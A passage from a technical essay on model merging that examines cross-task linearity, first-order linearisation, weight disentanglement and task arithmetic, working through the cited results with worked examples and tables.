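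The results were the same for the transformers. The plots cover every block of ViT-B/32, the last 12 blocks of ViT-L/14, and the last six blocks of T5's encoder and decoder. Omitting the early blocks of the larger networks probably matters little, since both parents receive the same input and their differences have to build up over successive blocks.

However, the transformer tests were easier in another way. According to the plot labels, the two parents were θ0 + 0.4τ1 and θ0 + 0.4τ2, each only 40% of the way from the base to the fine-tuned model, and the tests covered only their midpoint. Near the base, departures from linearity grow roughly with the square of the distance moved, while the difference between the parents grows in proportion to that distance. Scaling both task vectors by 0.4 should therefore reduce the error, relative to the difference between the parents, to about 40% of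 its value for the unscaled models. Only the plain network and ResNet-18 were tested with unscaled models fine-tuned on different tasks, and both are small networks with narrow pretraining.

### How much error can a high cosine hide?

The cosine can be near 1 even when the error is large compared with what fine-tuning changed. Suppose that, on some input, the features of both parents have length 1 and a mutual cosine of 0.90. They are then √(2 − 2·0.90) ≈ 0.45 apart, and their average has length 0.97. Now suppose the midpoint network's features have a cosine of 0.99 with that average and a length coefficient of exactly 1. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the features differ from the average by 0.97 · tan 8° ≈ 0.14, which is 31% of the distance between the parents' features.

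The baseline partly answers this objection, because it allows a reader to work out the relative error. For parents of equal length, a coefficient of 1 and cosines near 1, the error at the midpoint as a share of the distance between the parents is approximately

√[(1 − cosine) / (1 − baseline cosine)].

In the example this gives √(0.01/0.10) ≈ 32%. Because of the square root, a deviation that looks negligible beside its baseline can still stand for a sizeable error:

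| Deviation as a share of the baseline deviation | Error as a share of the distance between the parents |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 32% |
| 1/25 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 10% |

The first row is also consistent with a complete failure of interpolation. If the midpoint network had only the features of one parent, its cosine with the average in the example would be 0.975, its deviation would be a quarter of the baseline deviation, and its length coefficient would be exactly 1. The unmodified base model could do nearly as well. If the two fine-tuning runs changed its features by equal amounts, in directions perpendicular to each other and to the original features, the base features would have a cosine of about 0.97 with the average and a coefficient of 0.95.

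A deviation somewhat below the baseline is therefore weak evidence for CTL. Only a deviation well below a quarter of the baseline shows that the midpoint network combines features from both parents. Zhou and colleagues report deviations near 0, which suggests that many of their pairs meet this stricter threshold, but they don't report the error relative to the change that fine-tuning made. The more direct approach is to subtract the base model's features and compare only the changes, as Dai, Hu and colleagues later did with language models (see below).

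### Averaging weights as averaging features

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether the relation extends from two models to many, as it would have to if it is to explain model soups. For k models fine-tuned from one base, it becomes

f(ℓ)((θ1 + … + θk)/k) ≈ [f(ℓ)(θ1) + … + f(ℓ)(θk)]/k.

They tested this on two sets of ViT-B/32 models: five that they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with different settings, and ten of the 72 ImageNet models that Wortsman and colleagues had released. This time the parents were complete fine-tuned models, though all the models in a set had learned the same task. As a baseline, they used the mean cosine between the averaged network's features and each member's. Across all blocks, the deviation from the averaged features was close to 0 compared with this baseline, and the length coefficients were close to 1.

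On this account, averaging the weights of several models approximately averages their outputs at every layer, including the logits. This would explain why the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues performed about as well as ensembles.

Zhou and colleagues compared weight averaging with ensembling, using 20 of the 72 ImageNet models. They formed all 1,140 possible groups of three and measured the accuracy of each group's weight-averaged model and ensemble on 10,000 test images. The two accuracies were linearly correlated.

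This correlation is less informative than you might expect from the number of groups. Each model appears in 171 of them, so a single poor model lowers many points on the plot, and it does so for both methods. Some correlation would appear even if weight averaging and ensembling worked in different ways, as long as both did better with better members. The measurements of the features inside the networks are more convincing, because they compare the averaged network with the averaged features on the same images.

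### The transitivity conjecture

Zhou and colleagues derive the relation for many models from the relation for pairs by assuming that CTL is transitive: if θ1 and θ2 satisfy it, and θ2 and θ3 satisfy it, then so do θ1 and θ3. They state this as a conjecture and do not prove it.

Transitivity is needed as soon as there are three models. One can build their average in two stages, first mixing θ1 and θ2 into a new network θ′ and then mixing θ′ with θ3. The second stage requires CTL between θ′ and θ3, which is not one of the assumptions. The assumptions do imply CTL between θ′ and θ1, because both lie on the line from θ1 to θ2. CTL between θ1 and θ3 is assumed, so transitivity gives CTL between θ′ and θ3. The proof for k models repeats this step. Zhou et al.'s later theorem, which derives approximate weight disentanglement from CTL, also depends on the transitivity conjecture.

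Zhou and colleagues inferred transitivity from their experiments, in which θ1 and θ3 satisfied CTL whenever both pairs involving θ2 did. But they report CTL for all the pairs they tested, so these experiments are a weak test of the conjecture.

It is false for networks in general. The earlier network with one weight in each of its two layers and output w2·w1·x gives a counterexample. The three models have weights (w1, w2) equal to (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). Between the first and the second, w2 is zero, so the output stays at zero, and the hidden feature w1·x changes linearly. Between the second and the third, w1 is zero, so all the features are zero. Both pairs therefore satisfy CTL exactly. But halfway between the first and the third, the weights are (½, ½) and the output is x/4, while the average of the two models' outputs is zero. The second model could be a base from which two fine-tuning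 runs each changed a different layer.

Real training runs raise a similar problem. One training step changes the weights so little that the networks before and after it satisfy CTL almost exactly. We can therefore link two networks trained from the same random initialisation by a chain of such pairs, following one run back to the initialisation and the other forward from it. If transitivity held without limit, the two trained networks would also satisfy CTL and have no barrier between them. But Frankle and colleagues found that, for most of their networks, error between two such runs rises to the level of guessing. The small deviations from CTL add up over a long chain, so the conjecture can hold only within some region around the base. Zhou and colleagues don't say how large that region is.

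The result for many models may survive without the conjecture. Suppose each feature is a quadratic function of the weights over the region that contains the models. For each pair i and j, let e(i, j) be the difference between the feature at their midpoint and the average of their two features. Working through the algebra for an equal average of k models gives

error of the average = (4/k²) · (sum of e(i, j) over all pairs) = 2(1 − 1/k) · (mean of e(i, j)).

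The error for ten models is then 1.8 times the mean error for pairs, and it never exceeds twice that mean, however many models are combined. Good measurements on pairs would be enough to predict the error for larger sets, unless effects of third or higher order matter.

Other researchers have studied groups of models in terms of loss and accuracy. *Mode Combinability* (2023) reports that two separately trained ResNet-20s interpolated well with each other after each had its units reordered to match a third, even though the two were never matched directly. However, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) notes that low-loss lines between pairs of models do not establish a convex region of low loss, since a point on one line may not connect linearly to a point on another.

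The evidence is more favourable for runs that share their early training. In work from 2022, reprinted in a chapter of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis and colleagues found low loss throughout the high-dimensional region spanned by the endpoints of several such runs. Each endpoint was accurate, but only a few correct predictions were common to all of them, so the runs had not found the same solution. None of these experiments tests whether linearity of features is transitive.

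### What strengthens cross-task linearity

Zhou and colleagues varied four conditions to find out where CTL comes from. Two of the experiments used ResNet-18 and two five-class groups from CIFAR-100. When they increased pretraining from 0 to 20 epochs and kept fine-tuning at 10, the deviation fell and the length coefficients gathered around 1. When they kept pretraining at 10 epochs and varied fine-tuning from 0 to 20, the deviation rose slightly with the first epoch and the coefficients showed no clear trend. They concluded that the length of fine-tuning matters less than the length of pretraining.

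That conclusion covers only short runs. Five classes of CIFAR-100 contain 2,500 training images, so with a batch size of 64 an epoch takes about 40 steps, and the longest fine-tuning run took about 800. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) extends the test to language models and measures accuracy instead of features. It first examines a version of SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on mathematics problems for various numbers of steps. On the line between the starting model and each checkpoint, accuracy on school mathematics problems varied smoothly, with no pronounced dip.

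The second case is Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made from Qwen2.5 by continued pretraining on code. At all three sizes tested, the mixtures did worse than both endpoints, on the targeted skill and on other tasks. This would be hard to explain for two capable models if their logits had mixed linearly, so CTL probably fails for this pair. The length of fine-tuning may matter little within an ordinary run, but training on the scale of pretraining can evidently break the relation.

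In their other two experiments, Zhou and colleagues varied the data. They divided ImageNet into groups of ten classes, pretrained a ResNet-18 on one group and fine-tuned it separately on two others. As they replaced more of both fine-tuning sets with images from the pretraining group, the deviation fell. When they instead replaced images in one fine-tuning set with images from the other, the deviation hardly changed. CTL therefore seems to depend much more on how close the fine-tuning data is to the pretraining data than on how close the two tasks are to each other.

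The first of these results may have a simpler explanation. Fine-tuning tends to change a network little when it already fits the data, so replacing new images with familiar ones probably leaves both models nearer to the base. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the deviation that grows with the curvature and with the squared distance between the two models. The plots for these experiments show the deviation without dividing it by the difference between the parents' features, so a falling deviation could mean either that the network had become more linear or only that the models had moved less. The same ambiguity affects the experiment on the length of pretraining.

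### Later tests on large language models

Zhou and colleagues left a comprehensive study of large language models to later work. An appendix to their paper lists Llama-2-13B among the networks tested but gives results only for the vision transformers and T5. *MetaGPT* (2024) reported a check on Llama-2-7b-chat, in which three randomly chosen outputs changed almost linearly with the strength of a task vector. Three outputs are too few to draw strong conclusions about a model that computes thousands of features in every layer.

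Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, came closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on mathematics, coding and translation between Chinese and English, and then combined two or three of the resulting task vectors with various weights. They applied the two measures of Zhou and colleagues to the changes in the features, after subtracting the base model's features. Writing Δf for such a change, the relation they tested is

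Δf(θ0 + α1τ1 + α2τ2) ≈ α1Δf(θ0 + τ1) + α2Δf(θ0 + τ2).

When the weights sum to one, the base features cancel and this becomes the relation that CTL requires. The weights summed to one in four of the 25 combinations that Zhou et al. tried on each pair.

The direction of the change matched the prediction fairly well. For whole models, the cosine between the actual and predicted changes was clearly higher than the cosine between the changes for different tasks. This comparison has a milder form of the same weakness as before. If two tasks change the features by equal amounts in perpendicular directions, a merged model that kept only one of the changes would still have a cosine of 0.71 with their average. The length of the change matched the prediction much better within single layers, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks than for whole models.

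They also measured how the output features change on the way from the base to a single fine-tuned model, this time including two Qwen models. They placed 11 evenly spaced networks on the line and calculated the distance between the features of every two of them, as a share of the distance between the endpoints. If the features changed linearly, networks three steps apart would be 0.3 apart, and so on. Their non-linearity score adds up the squared departures from these values. Dividing it by the number of ordered pairs (110) and taking the square root gives a typical departure, which is easier to interpret:

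| Model | Distance left to the fine-tuned model at the halfway point | Typical departure, whole model | Typical departure, single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear change | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-2-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Qwen-2.5-7B departs most from linearity. Between α = 0.5 and α = 0.6, its remaining distance to the fine-tuned model falls from 0.73 to 0.43, so nearly a third of the approach happens in a tenth of the line. Dai and colleagues suspect a connection with the model's greater general ability but did not test this. Llama-2-7B looks almost perfectly linear when measured only by its distance from the fine-tuned model. Its typical departure of 0.16 comes mostly from distances between other points on the line, so the features follow a bent path between the two endpoints.

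The good results for single layers do not establish CTL. In those measurements, every version of a layer received the base model's features as input, so errors from earlier layers could not reach it. CTL concerns the features that the whole network computes from the original input, and errors can accumulate across its layers.

This matters in practice for the merging method of Dai and colleagues, who assumed linearity and solved for the weights that should bring the merged features closest to those of each fine-tuned model. For mathematics and translation on Llama-2-13B, a single pair of weights for the whole network gave an average score of 18.9, compared with 64.7 for ordinary task arithmetic. In one of the three trials, the calculated weights were −1.08 and 1.65, far outside the range of interpolation. Separate weights for each attention and feed-forward block gave 66.1. With all three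 tasks, however, the whole-network calculation nearly matched the block-by-block version, scoring 50.7 against 51.1.

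## Is a fine-tuned network linear in its weights? The first-order approximation test

If a network were a linear function of its weights, interpolating between the weights of two fine-tuned models would interpolate their features exactly, which would explain cross-task linearity (CTL). No useful deep network is linear in its weights everywhere, but any smooth function is approximately linear close enough to a given point. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so they may stay in the region around the base where the network is nearly linear. Wortsman et al. (2022) suggested that this is why arithmetic on weights works.

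### The expansion at the base

The first-order Taylor expansion replaces the network with its value and slope at the base. For a task vector τ,

f_lin(θ0 + τ; x) = f(θ0; x) + J(x)τ,

where J(x), the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight, taken at θ0. The approximation is linear in τ but still depends on the input x in as complicated a way as the network does.

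For the small network with output w2·w1·x and base weights (1, 1), the first-order expansion gives (1 + u1 + u2)x when the weights change by u1 and u2. The true output is (1 + u1 + u2 + u1u2)x. If both weights grow by 0.1, the expansion gives 1.2x and the network outputs 1.21x. If both grow by 1, the expansion gives 3x and the network outputs 4x.

Interpolating the weights of two linearised networks interpolates their outputs exactly, because f_lin(αθ1 + (1−α)θ2; x) equals αf_lin(θ1; x) + (1−α)f_lin(θ2; x) for every α. In theory, the first-order expansion stays accurate throughout training as a network's width goes to infinity. Its accuracy for a real fine-tuned network has to be tested experimentally.

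### Linearising after fine-tuning, or before

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, ran this experiment on CLIP vision transformers of three sizes, fine-tuning each separately on the eight image datasets that Zhou and colleagues later used.

They linearised the networks in two ways. Post-hoc linearisation takes the task vector from ordinary fine-tuning and inserts it into the linearised model, f_lin. If fine-tuning stayed in the linear region, the result should perform like the ordinary fine-tuned network. Linear fine-tuning trains f_lin from the start, which produces a different task vector, optimised for that model. Its results show how much a linear model can learn, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning is linear.

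To merge the models, they added all eight task vectors to the base with one shared coefficient, tuned separately for each method on held-out data. They report single-task accuracies only in plots, so I estimated the values below by dividing the merged accuracy by the share of single-task accuracy that the merged model kept. The estimates are approximate because that share is an average of eight ratios.

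| Network and method | Single task (estimate) | Merged, average of eight tasks | Share kept after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, base model | 48.4% (exact) | – | – |
| ViT-B/32, ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 71.4% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B/32, post-hoc linearisation | 70% | 57.1% | 81.9% |
| ViT-B/32, linear fine-tuning | 90% | 76.5% | 85.4% |
| ViT-L/14, base model | 64.4% (exact) | – | – |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary fine-tuning | 96% | 85.1% | 88.8% |
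| ViT-L/14, post-hoc linearisation | 84% | 75.2% | 90.0% |
| ViT-L/14, linear fine-tuning | 95% | 88.5% | 93.5% |

Post-hoc linearisation clearly fails the single-task test. On ViT-B/32, the linearised model is about 23 percentage points less accurate than the fine-tuned network, so the two must disagree on at least that share of the images. Linearisation keeps roughly half of the accuracy that fine-tuning gained over the base, and about 60% on the larger ViT-L/14.

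The non-linear part matters for merging as well as for single tasks, since merged accuracies fall by 10 to 14 points when f_lin replaces the real network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that linearity does not explain why task arithmetic works in ordinary networks.

Yet linearised models keep a larger share of their single-task accuracy when merged. Post-hoc linearisation does worse overall only because it starts from much weaker models. Linear fine-tuning recovers most of that lost single-task accuracy, and its merged models beat the ordinary ones by 3 to 6 points. Linear fine-tuning also did better at removing a skill. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted a task vector from ViT-B/32 while keeping at least 95% of its ImageNet accuracy, accuracy on the target task fell from 48.4% to 24.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 10.9% with linear fine-tuning.

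The advantage of linear fine-tuning depends on the linearised network being able to learn the tasks. A ViT-B/16 pretrained only to classify ImageNet photographs kept 66.1% of its single-task accuracy after linear fine-tuning and merging, compared with 52.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and merging. But its merged accuracy was lower with linear fine-tuning (41.8% against 54.9%). A linearised network also takes two to three times as long to run, because every step computes a derivative as well as a value.

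The gap between ordinary and linearised models narrows as the CLIP models grow. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight has to change less in a larger network, which keeps the network closer to its first-order expansion. This trend may not hold for language models, since Dai and colleagues found a larger departure from linearity in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Qwen-2-0.5B, although the two models also differ in pretraining.

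### Weight disentanglement

Linearity isn't enough for merging either. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with vision transformers that started from random weights. With linear fine-tuning, ViT-B/32 averaged 27.8% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors gave 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. In a linearised network, the output changes from each task vector add exactly, whatever the starting weights, so some other property of pretrained networks must make merging work.

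They call the missing property weight disentanglement. Let D1, …, DT be the sets of possible inputs for T tasks, with no input in common. A network is weight disentangled with respect to the task vectors τ1, …, τT if

f(θ0 + α1τ1 + … + αTτT; x) = g1(x; α1τ1) + … + gT(x; αTτT) + g0(x),

where each gt is zero for every x outside Dt, and g0 is zero for every x that belongs to any of the tasks. On an input from task t, only gt remains, so the merged network gives the same output as the base plus αtτt alone. On an input from none of the tasks, it gives the base model's output. The definition does not require gt to be linear in the weights, nor does it require the model to be any good at its task.

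Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure how far a network falls short by counting changed predictions. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is the fraction of task 1 inputs on which the merged model and the model with only α1τ1 added predict different classes, plus the corresponding fraction for task 2. In ordinary CLIP models, this error was small near the base and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. It stayed low over a much wider region in linearised models and was high throughout in networks fine-tuned from random weights.

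Adding τ2 to a linearised model changes its output on an input x from task 1 by J(x)τ2, whatever τ1 is. This change is the interference, so disentanglement requires J(x)τ2 to be zero on task 1's inputs, which linearity does not guarantee. What a linearised model learns from one image affects its output on another in proportion to the inner product of the two images' gradients, called the neural tangent kernel. In pretrained CLIP, the functions that this kernel uses to represent a task were concentrated on that task's own images, much more so than in a randomly initialised network.

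Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, turn this into a training penalty. Averaged over the inputs of task 1, the squared change in the output is

mean of |J(x)τ2|² = τ2ᵀG1τ2, with G1 = mean of J(x)ᵀJ(x).

Fine-tuning on task 2 with this penalty keeps τ2 away from directions that matter to task 1. Once G1 has been computed, the penalty can be calculated without task 1's data, which may be private. The full matrix has one row and one column per weight, so Porrello and colleagues approximate it layer by layer, using products of two much smaller matrices.

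CTL and weight disentanglement are easy to confuse, partly because Zhou and colleagues derive a version of the latter from the former. Assuming transitivity, they show that the output of a model with k edits is approximately a sum of k + 1 terms, with

gi = f(θ0 + (k+1)αiτi; x)/(k+1) and g0 = f(θ0; x)/(k+1).

This has the additive form of the definition, but the terms do not vanish on other tasks' inputs. CTL therefore implies that the effects of edits add up, but not that each edit affects only its own task. In the extreme case of the linearised networks with random starting weights, the outputs satisfy the additive relation exactly, but the merged models are useless.

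### The apparent conflict with cross-task linearity

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuned networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues find that the linear approximation at the base model misses about half of what fine-tuning achieves. Both groups studied the same kind of model, CLIP vision transformers fine-tuned on the same eight datasets.

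In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues reply that the two results are compatible. An accurate Taylor expansion would explain CTL, but CTL does not require one. They measured approximate linearity in the features of the actual networks and assumed no linearisation in their theory. They also regard strict weight disentanglement as too idealised for real models and offer CTL as a relaxed version of it.

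This reply is logically sound, but it doesn't explain how a network can be far from its expansion at the base and still mix features almost linearly. The Taylor test extrapolates from the slope at θ0 to θ1. The interpolation test compares a network between θ1 and θ2 with the average of those two endpoints, without using the slope at θ0. Curvature affects both tests, but not equally.

### The interpolation gap

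Suppose that one feature is a quadratic function of the weights near the base, with gradient g and Hessian H:

f(θ0 + τ) = f(θ0) + gᵀτ + ½τᵀHτ.

The interpolation gap is the interpolated network's feature minus the interpolation of the two parents' features. The constant and linear terms cancel, which leaves

½[(ατ1 + (1−α)τ2)ᵀH(ατ1 + (1−α)τ2) − ατ1ᵀHτ1 − (1−α)τ2ᵀHτ2].

After one multiplies out the first product, the coefficient of τ1ᵀHτ1 is α² − α = −α(1−α), and that of τ2ᵀHτ2 is (1−α)² − (1−α), which is also −α(1−α). The cross term is 2α(1−α)τ1ᵀHτ2. With d = θ1 − θ2 = τ1 − τ2, these combine into

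gap = −½α(1−α)dᵀHd.

The gap is zero at both endpoints and largest in magnitude at the midpoint, where it is −⅛dᵀHd. It depends on the two models only through their difference d. The first-order Taylor expansion around the base has error ½τ1ᵀHτ1 at the first model, which depends on that model's displacement τ1 from the base.

Theorem 5.1 of Zhou and colleagues extends this to functions that aren't quadratic. It assumes that f has a single number as its output, that it is three times differentiable on an open convex set of weights, and that the norm of its Hessian at θ0 is at most λmax. Then

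|gap| ≤ ½α(1−α)λmax|θ1 − θ2|² + E,

where the remainder E is of the order of the cubed distances from the base to the two models and to their mixture. One can apply the theorem to each feature in turn. It guarantees little by itself, because it gives no constant for E, and the cubic terms could dominate when the models are far from the base. Networks with ReLU also don't meet the smoothness assumption exactly, since ReLU has a kink at zero. In the other direction, the bound may greatly overstate the gap, because it assumes that d points in the direction of greatest curvature.

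Zhou and colleagues checked the theorem on ResNet-20 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with different settings. The product of λmax and the squared distance explained 90% of the variation in the midpoint gap, compared with 78% for λmax alone and 84% for the squared distance alone. All pairs fine-tuned from one base share its λmax, so the comparison must have included several bases. They used the loss as f, and all the models had learned the same task, so the check supports the form of the bound but doesn't test it on features or across tasks.

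### Two worked examples

For a two-layer linear network with output W2W1x, the error term derived earlier for commutativity is the whole gap. If the two models' matrices differ by ΔW1 and ΔW2, the gap at the midpoint is

−¼ΔW2ΔW1x.

With one weight per layer, this gives:

| Weights of the two models | Average of the two outputs | Output at the midpoint | Gap | Gap as a share of the difference between the outputs |
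|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.975, 0.975) and (1.025, 1.025) | 1.000625x | x | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| (0.75, 0.75) and (1.25, 1.25) | 1.0625x | x | 6% | 6% |

Each layer differs by 5% in the first row and by 50% in the second. The gap grows a hundredfold, while its share of the difference between the two models grows only tenfold. If the models differed in just one layer, one of the two factors would be zero and so would the gap.

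The second example compares the gap with the Taylor error directly. Let the curvature be the same in every direction, so that τᵀHτ = h|τ|², and let both task vectors have length r. The Taylor error at either model is then ½hr². If the task vectors are orthogonal, |d|² = 2r², and the size of the midpoint gap is ⅛h · 2r² = ¼hr², which is half the Taylor error. For an angle φ between the task vectors, the ratio is (1 − cos φ)/2:

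| Angle between the task vectors | Midpoint gap as a share of the Taylor error |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0% |
| 60° | 25% |
| 90° | 50% |
| 180° | 100% |

So geometry only partly resolves the conflict. For unrelated edits, which we expect to be nearly orthogonal, interpolation still has half the error of extrapolation from the base. Models fine-tuned on the same task do somewhat better. At 70 degrees, the rough angle estimated earlier for the networks of Neyshabur and colleagues, interpolation has 33% of the error of extrapolation.

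Distance from the base model probably accounts for more. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues ran the single-task test on complete fine-tuned models, whereas the CTL tests on transformers used only 40% of each task vector. At that distance, a quadratic error is 16% of its size at the complete model. Orthogonal edits halve this again, so the midpoint gap would be 8% of the Taylor error at the complete model.

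Suppose a complete model's Taylor error is half the size of the linear part of its feature change, and two tasks change the features by equal amounts in perpendicular directions. At 40% strength, the midpoint gap would be about 7% of the distance between the parents' features. In the measure Zhou and colleagues plotted, that would be a deviation of about 1/200 of the baseline. A network could therefore fail the Taylor test badly and still look almost perfectly linear in the CTL test.

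The same reasoning explains why linearisation also fails for merged models. At a coefficient of 0.4, the sum of eight orthogonal task vectors of equal length is 0.4 · √8 ≈ 1.1 times as far from the base as a single fine-tuned model. Merging many tasks therefore does not keep the network near the base weights, around which it is linearised, even when each edit is small.

Curvature in real networks is far from uniform, so a pair of fine-tuned models can pass either test and fail the other. If both task vectors have the same component along the only curved direction, that component cancels in d, and the gap is zero however large the Taylor error. The reverse happens in the two-weight network at (1, 1) when one edit changes only the first weight and the other only the second. The expansion is exact for both models, but the midpoint has a gap because the two changes multiply each other.

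### Training ordinary networks to behave linearly

Linear fine-tuning produces task vectors that combine well, but the resulting network is slow to run and somewhat less able to learn. *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues, May 2026) describes DELTA, a method for transferring the useful behaviour to an ordinary network.

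For each task, DELTA trains two models from the same base at the same time: a linearised teacher and an ordinary student. Both are trained with a penalty on changes to the features of unrelated inputs, similar to the one Porrello and colleagues introduced. DELTA calculates this penalty from a general reference dataset, such as a sample of ImageNet-21k, so it doesn't require knowing in advance which tasks will be merged. The student is also trained to match the teacher's last hidden features. At each training step, DELTA scales both task vectors by the same random factor between 0.5 and 1 before comparing the features, which pushes the student to respond linearly along the second half of the path from the base to its fine-tuned weights.

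Sommariva and colleagues compared DELTA with earlier methods on the eight image tasks and on six text tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives average accuracy after merging. "Coefficient 1" means they added the task vectors without tuning the coefficient.

| Method | ViT-B/32, coefficient 1 | ViT-B/32, tuned | ViT-L/14, tuned | T5-base (text), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
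| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% | 73.5% | 84.5% | 78.2% |
| Linear fine-tuning | 77.4% | 78.9% | 88.0% | 76.4% |
| Linear fine-tuning with the penalty of Porrello and colleagues | 86.0% | 86.1% | 91.6% | 79.5% |
| DELTA | 88.3% | 88.3% | 92.7% | 82.4% |
| Separate ordinary models, not merged | 92.8% | 92.8% | 95.8% | 85.9% |

DELTA's merged image models come within about 3 to 5 points of separate models for each task and need no coefficient tuning. On the text tasks, a linearised method that uses the other tasks' data during training matched DELTA at 82.5%.

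On ViT-B/32, merged accuracy fell from 88.3% to 84.2% without the teacher and to 81.1% without the penalty. Keeping each edit within its own task seems to contribute more than linearity does, which fits the argument of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues. On T5, either part alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by less than a point, and the two together improved on it by about four.

Sommariva and colleagues also tested linearity directly, by comparing the average of the eight students' last-hidden-layer features with those of the network at their average weights. CTL requires the two to be approximately equal. The difference was close to zero and much smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning, mainly because of the teacher. However, they did not divide this difference by the distance between the students' features, so some of the improvement may come from the students having moved less. They suspect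 that DELTA works by keeping the weights near the base.

The student does not get all the benefits of linearisation. When Sommariva and colleagues subtracted a task vector from ViT-B/32, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 9.6% with DELTA and to 20.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, but the linearised models of Porrello and colleagues reached 2.8%. Each DELTA training step also took 3.6 to 3.9 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning and used twice the memory, although the finished network runs at normal speed. Because DELTA changes the fine-tuning itself, it can't improve task vectors from models that others have already released.

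The evidence for generative language models is still preliminary. Sommariva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct separately for helpfulness and for shorter answers, using the teacher but not the penalty, and combined the two task vectors in varying proportions. By a reward model's scores, the trade-off between the two qualities was about as good as with linear fine-tuning. DELTA's combined models ranked pairs of answers correctly more often than those from ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly less often than those from linear fine-tuning.

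## Adding and subtracting task vectors: what linearity near the base permits

Interpolation produces only models that lie between two fine-tuned ones. Task arithmetic also uses sums and differences of task vectors, which lead outside that line. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the method and tested it on image classifiers and language models. To combine k skills, they form

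θnew = θ0 + λ(τ1 + … + τk)

and choose the single coefficient λ on held-out data. To weaken one skill, they use θ0 − λτ.

### Addition and subtraction in practice

To test addition, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the eight image datasets that Ortiz-Jimenez, Zhou and others later adopted. They measured a merged model's accuracy on each task as a share of the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task alone. Adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of that accuracy on average over all pairs of tasks. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for a single model trained on all eight datasets. Addition is clearly worse than joint training, but it needs no training data or new training run when someone adds a task. Merging pairs of T5 models that other people had fine-tuned for different text tasks kept 96.7%.

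Merging has produced only small gains in general ability in more recent language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged up to 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Task arithmetic was the only one of six merging methods that reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1% across 16 benchmarks. The study tested whether merging makes a better all-round model, which is a harder goal than keeping each version's speciality.

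Subtraction worked well on the CLIP models. In ViT-L/14, it cut average accuracy on the unwanted task from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. The ImageNet loss is small partly because Ilharco and colleagues used the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy, so the drop on the unwanted task is a better measure of success. A random vector with the same length as the task vector in every layer also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, but left 60.9% on the unwanted task. Training the model directly to do badly on the task removed the skill but lowered ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%.

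"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" tried to make GPT-2 less toxic by fine-tuning it on online comments with high toxicity ratings and subtracting the resulting task vector from the base model. It used the largest λ that kept perplexity on Wikipedia text within 0.5 of the base's. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each model, all continuing the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial".

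| Model | Toxic texts, base | Fine-tuned on toxic comments | Task vector subtracted | Random vector added | Perplexity, base and after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.7% | 62.9% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 25.2 and 25.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 54.5% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 18.5 and 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 57% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 16.4 and 16.9 |

The sixfold reduction in GPT-2 Large is convincing. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse, leaving 1.8% of texts toxic and raising perplexity to 17.2. In GPT-2 Small, 25 texts in a thousand were toxic, compared with 32 for a random vector, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

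Ilharco and colleagues also combined addition and subtraction to form task analogies. To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled Yelp data, they took the task vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added a vector from language modelling on Yelp text, and subtracted the corresponding vector for Amazon text. With T5-base, this reached 93.0% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for a model fine-tuned on labelled Amazon reviews and 93.4% for one fine-tuned on labelled Yelp reviews.

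### The same operations on features

Zhou and colleagues explain both operations with cross-task linearity (CTL). The model θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2) is the midpoint between θ0 + 2λτ1 and θ0 + 2λτ2. If those two models satisfy CTL, then at every layer

f(θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2)) ≈ ½f(θ0 + 2λτ1) + ½f(θ0 + 2λτ2).

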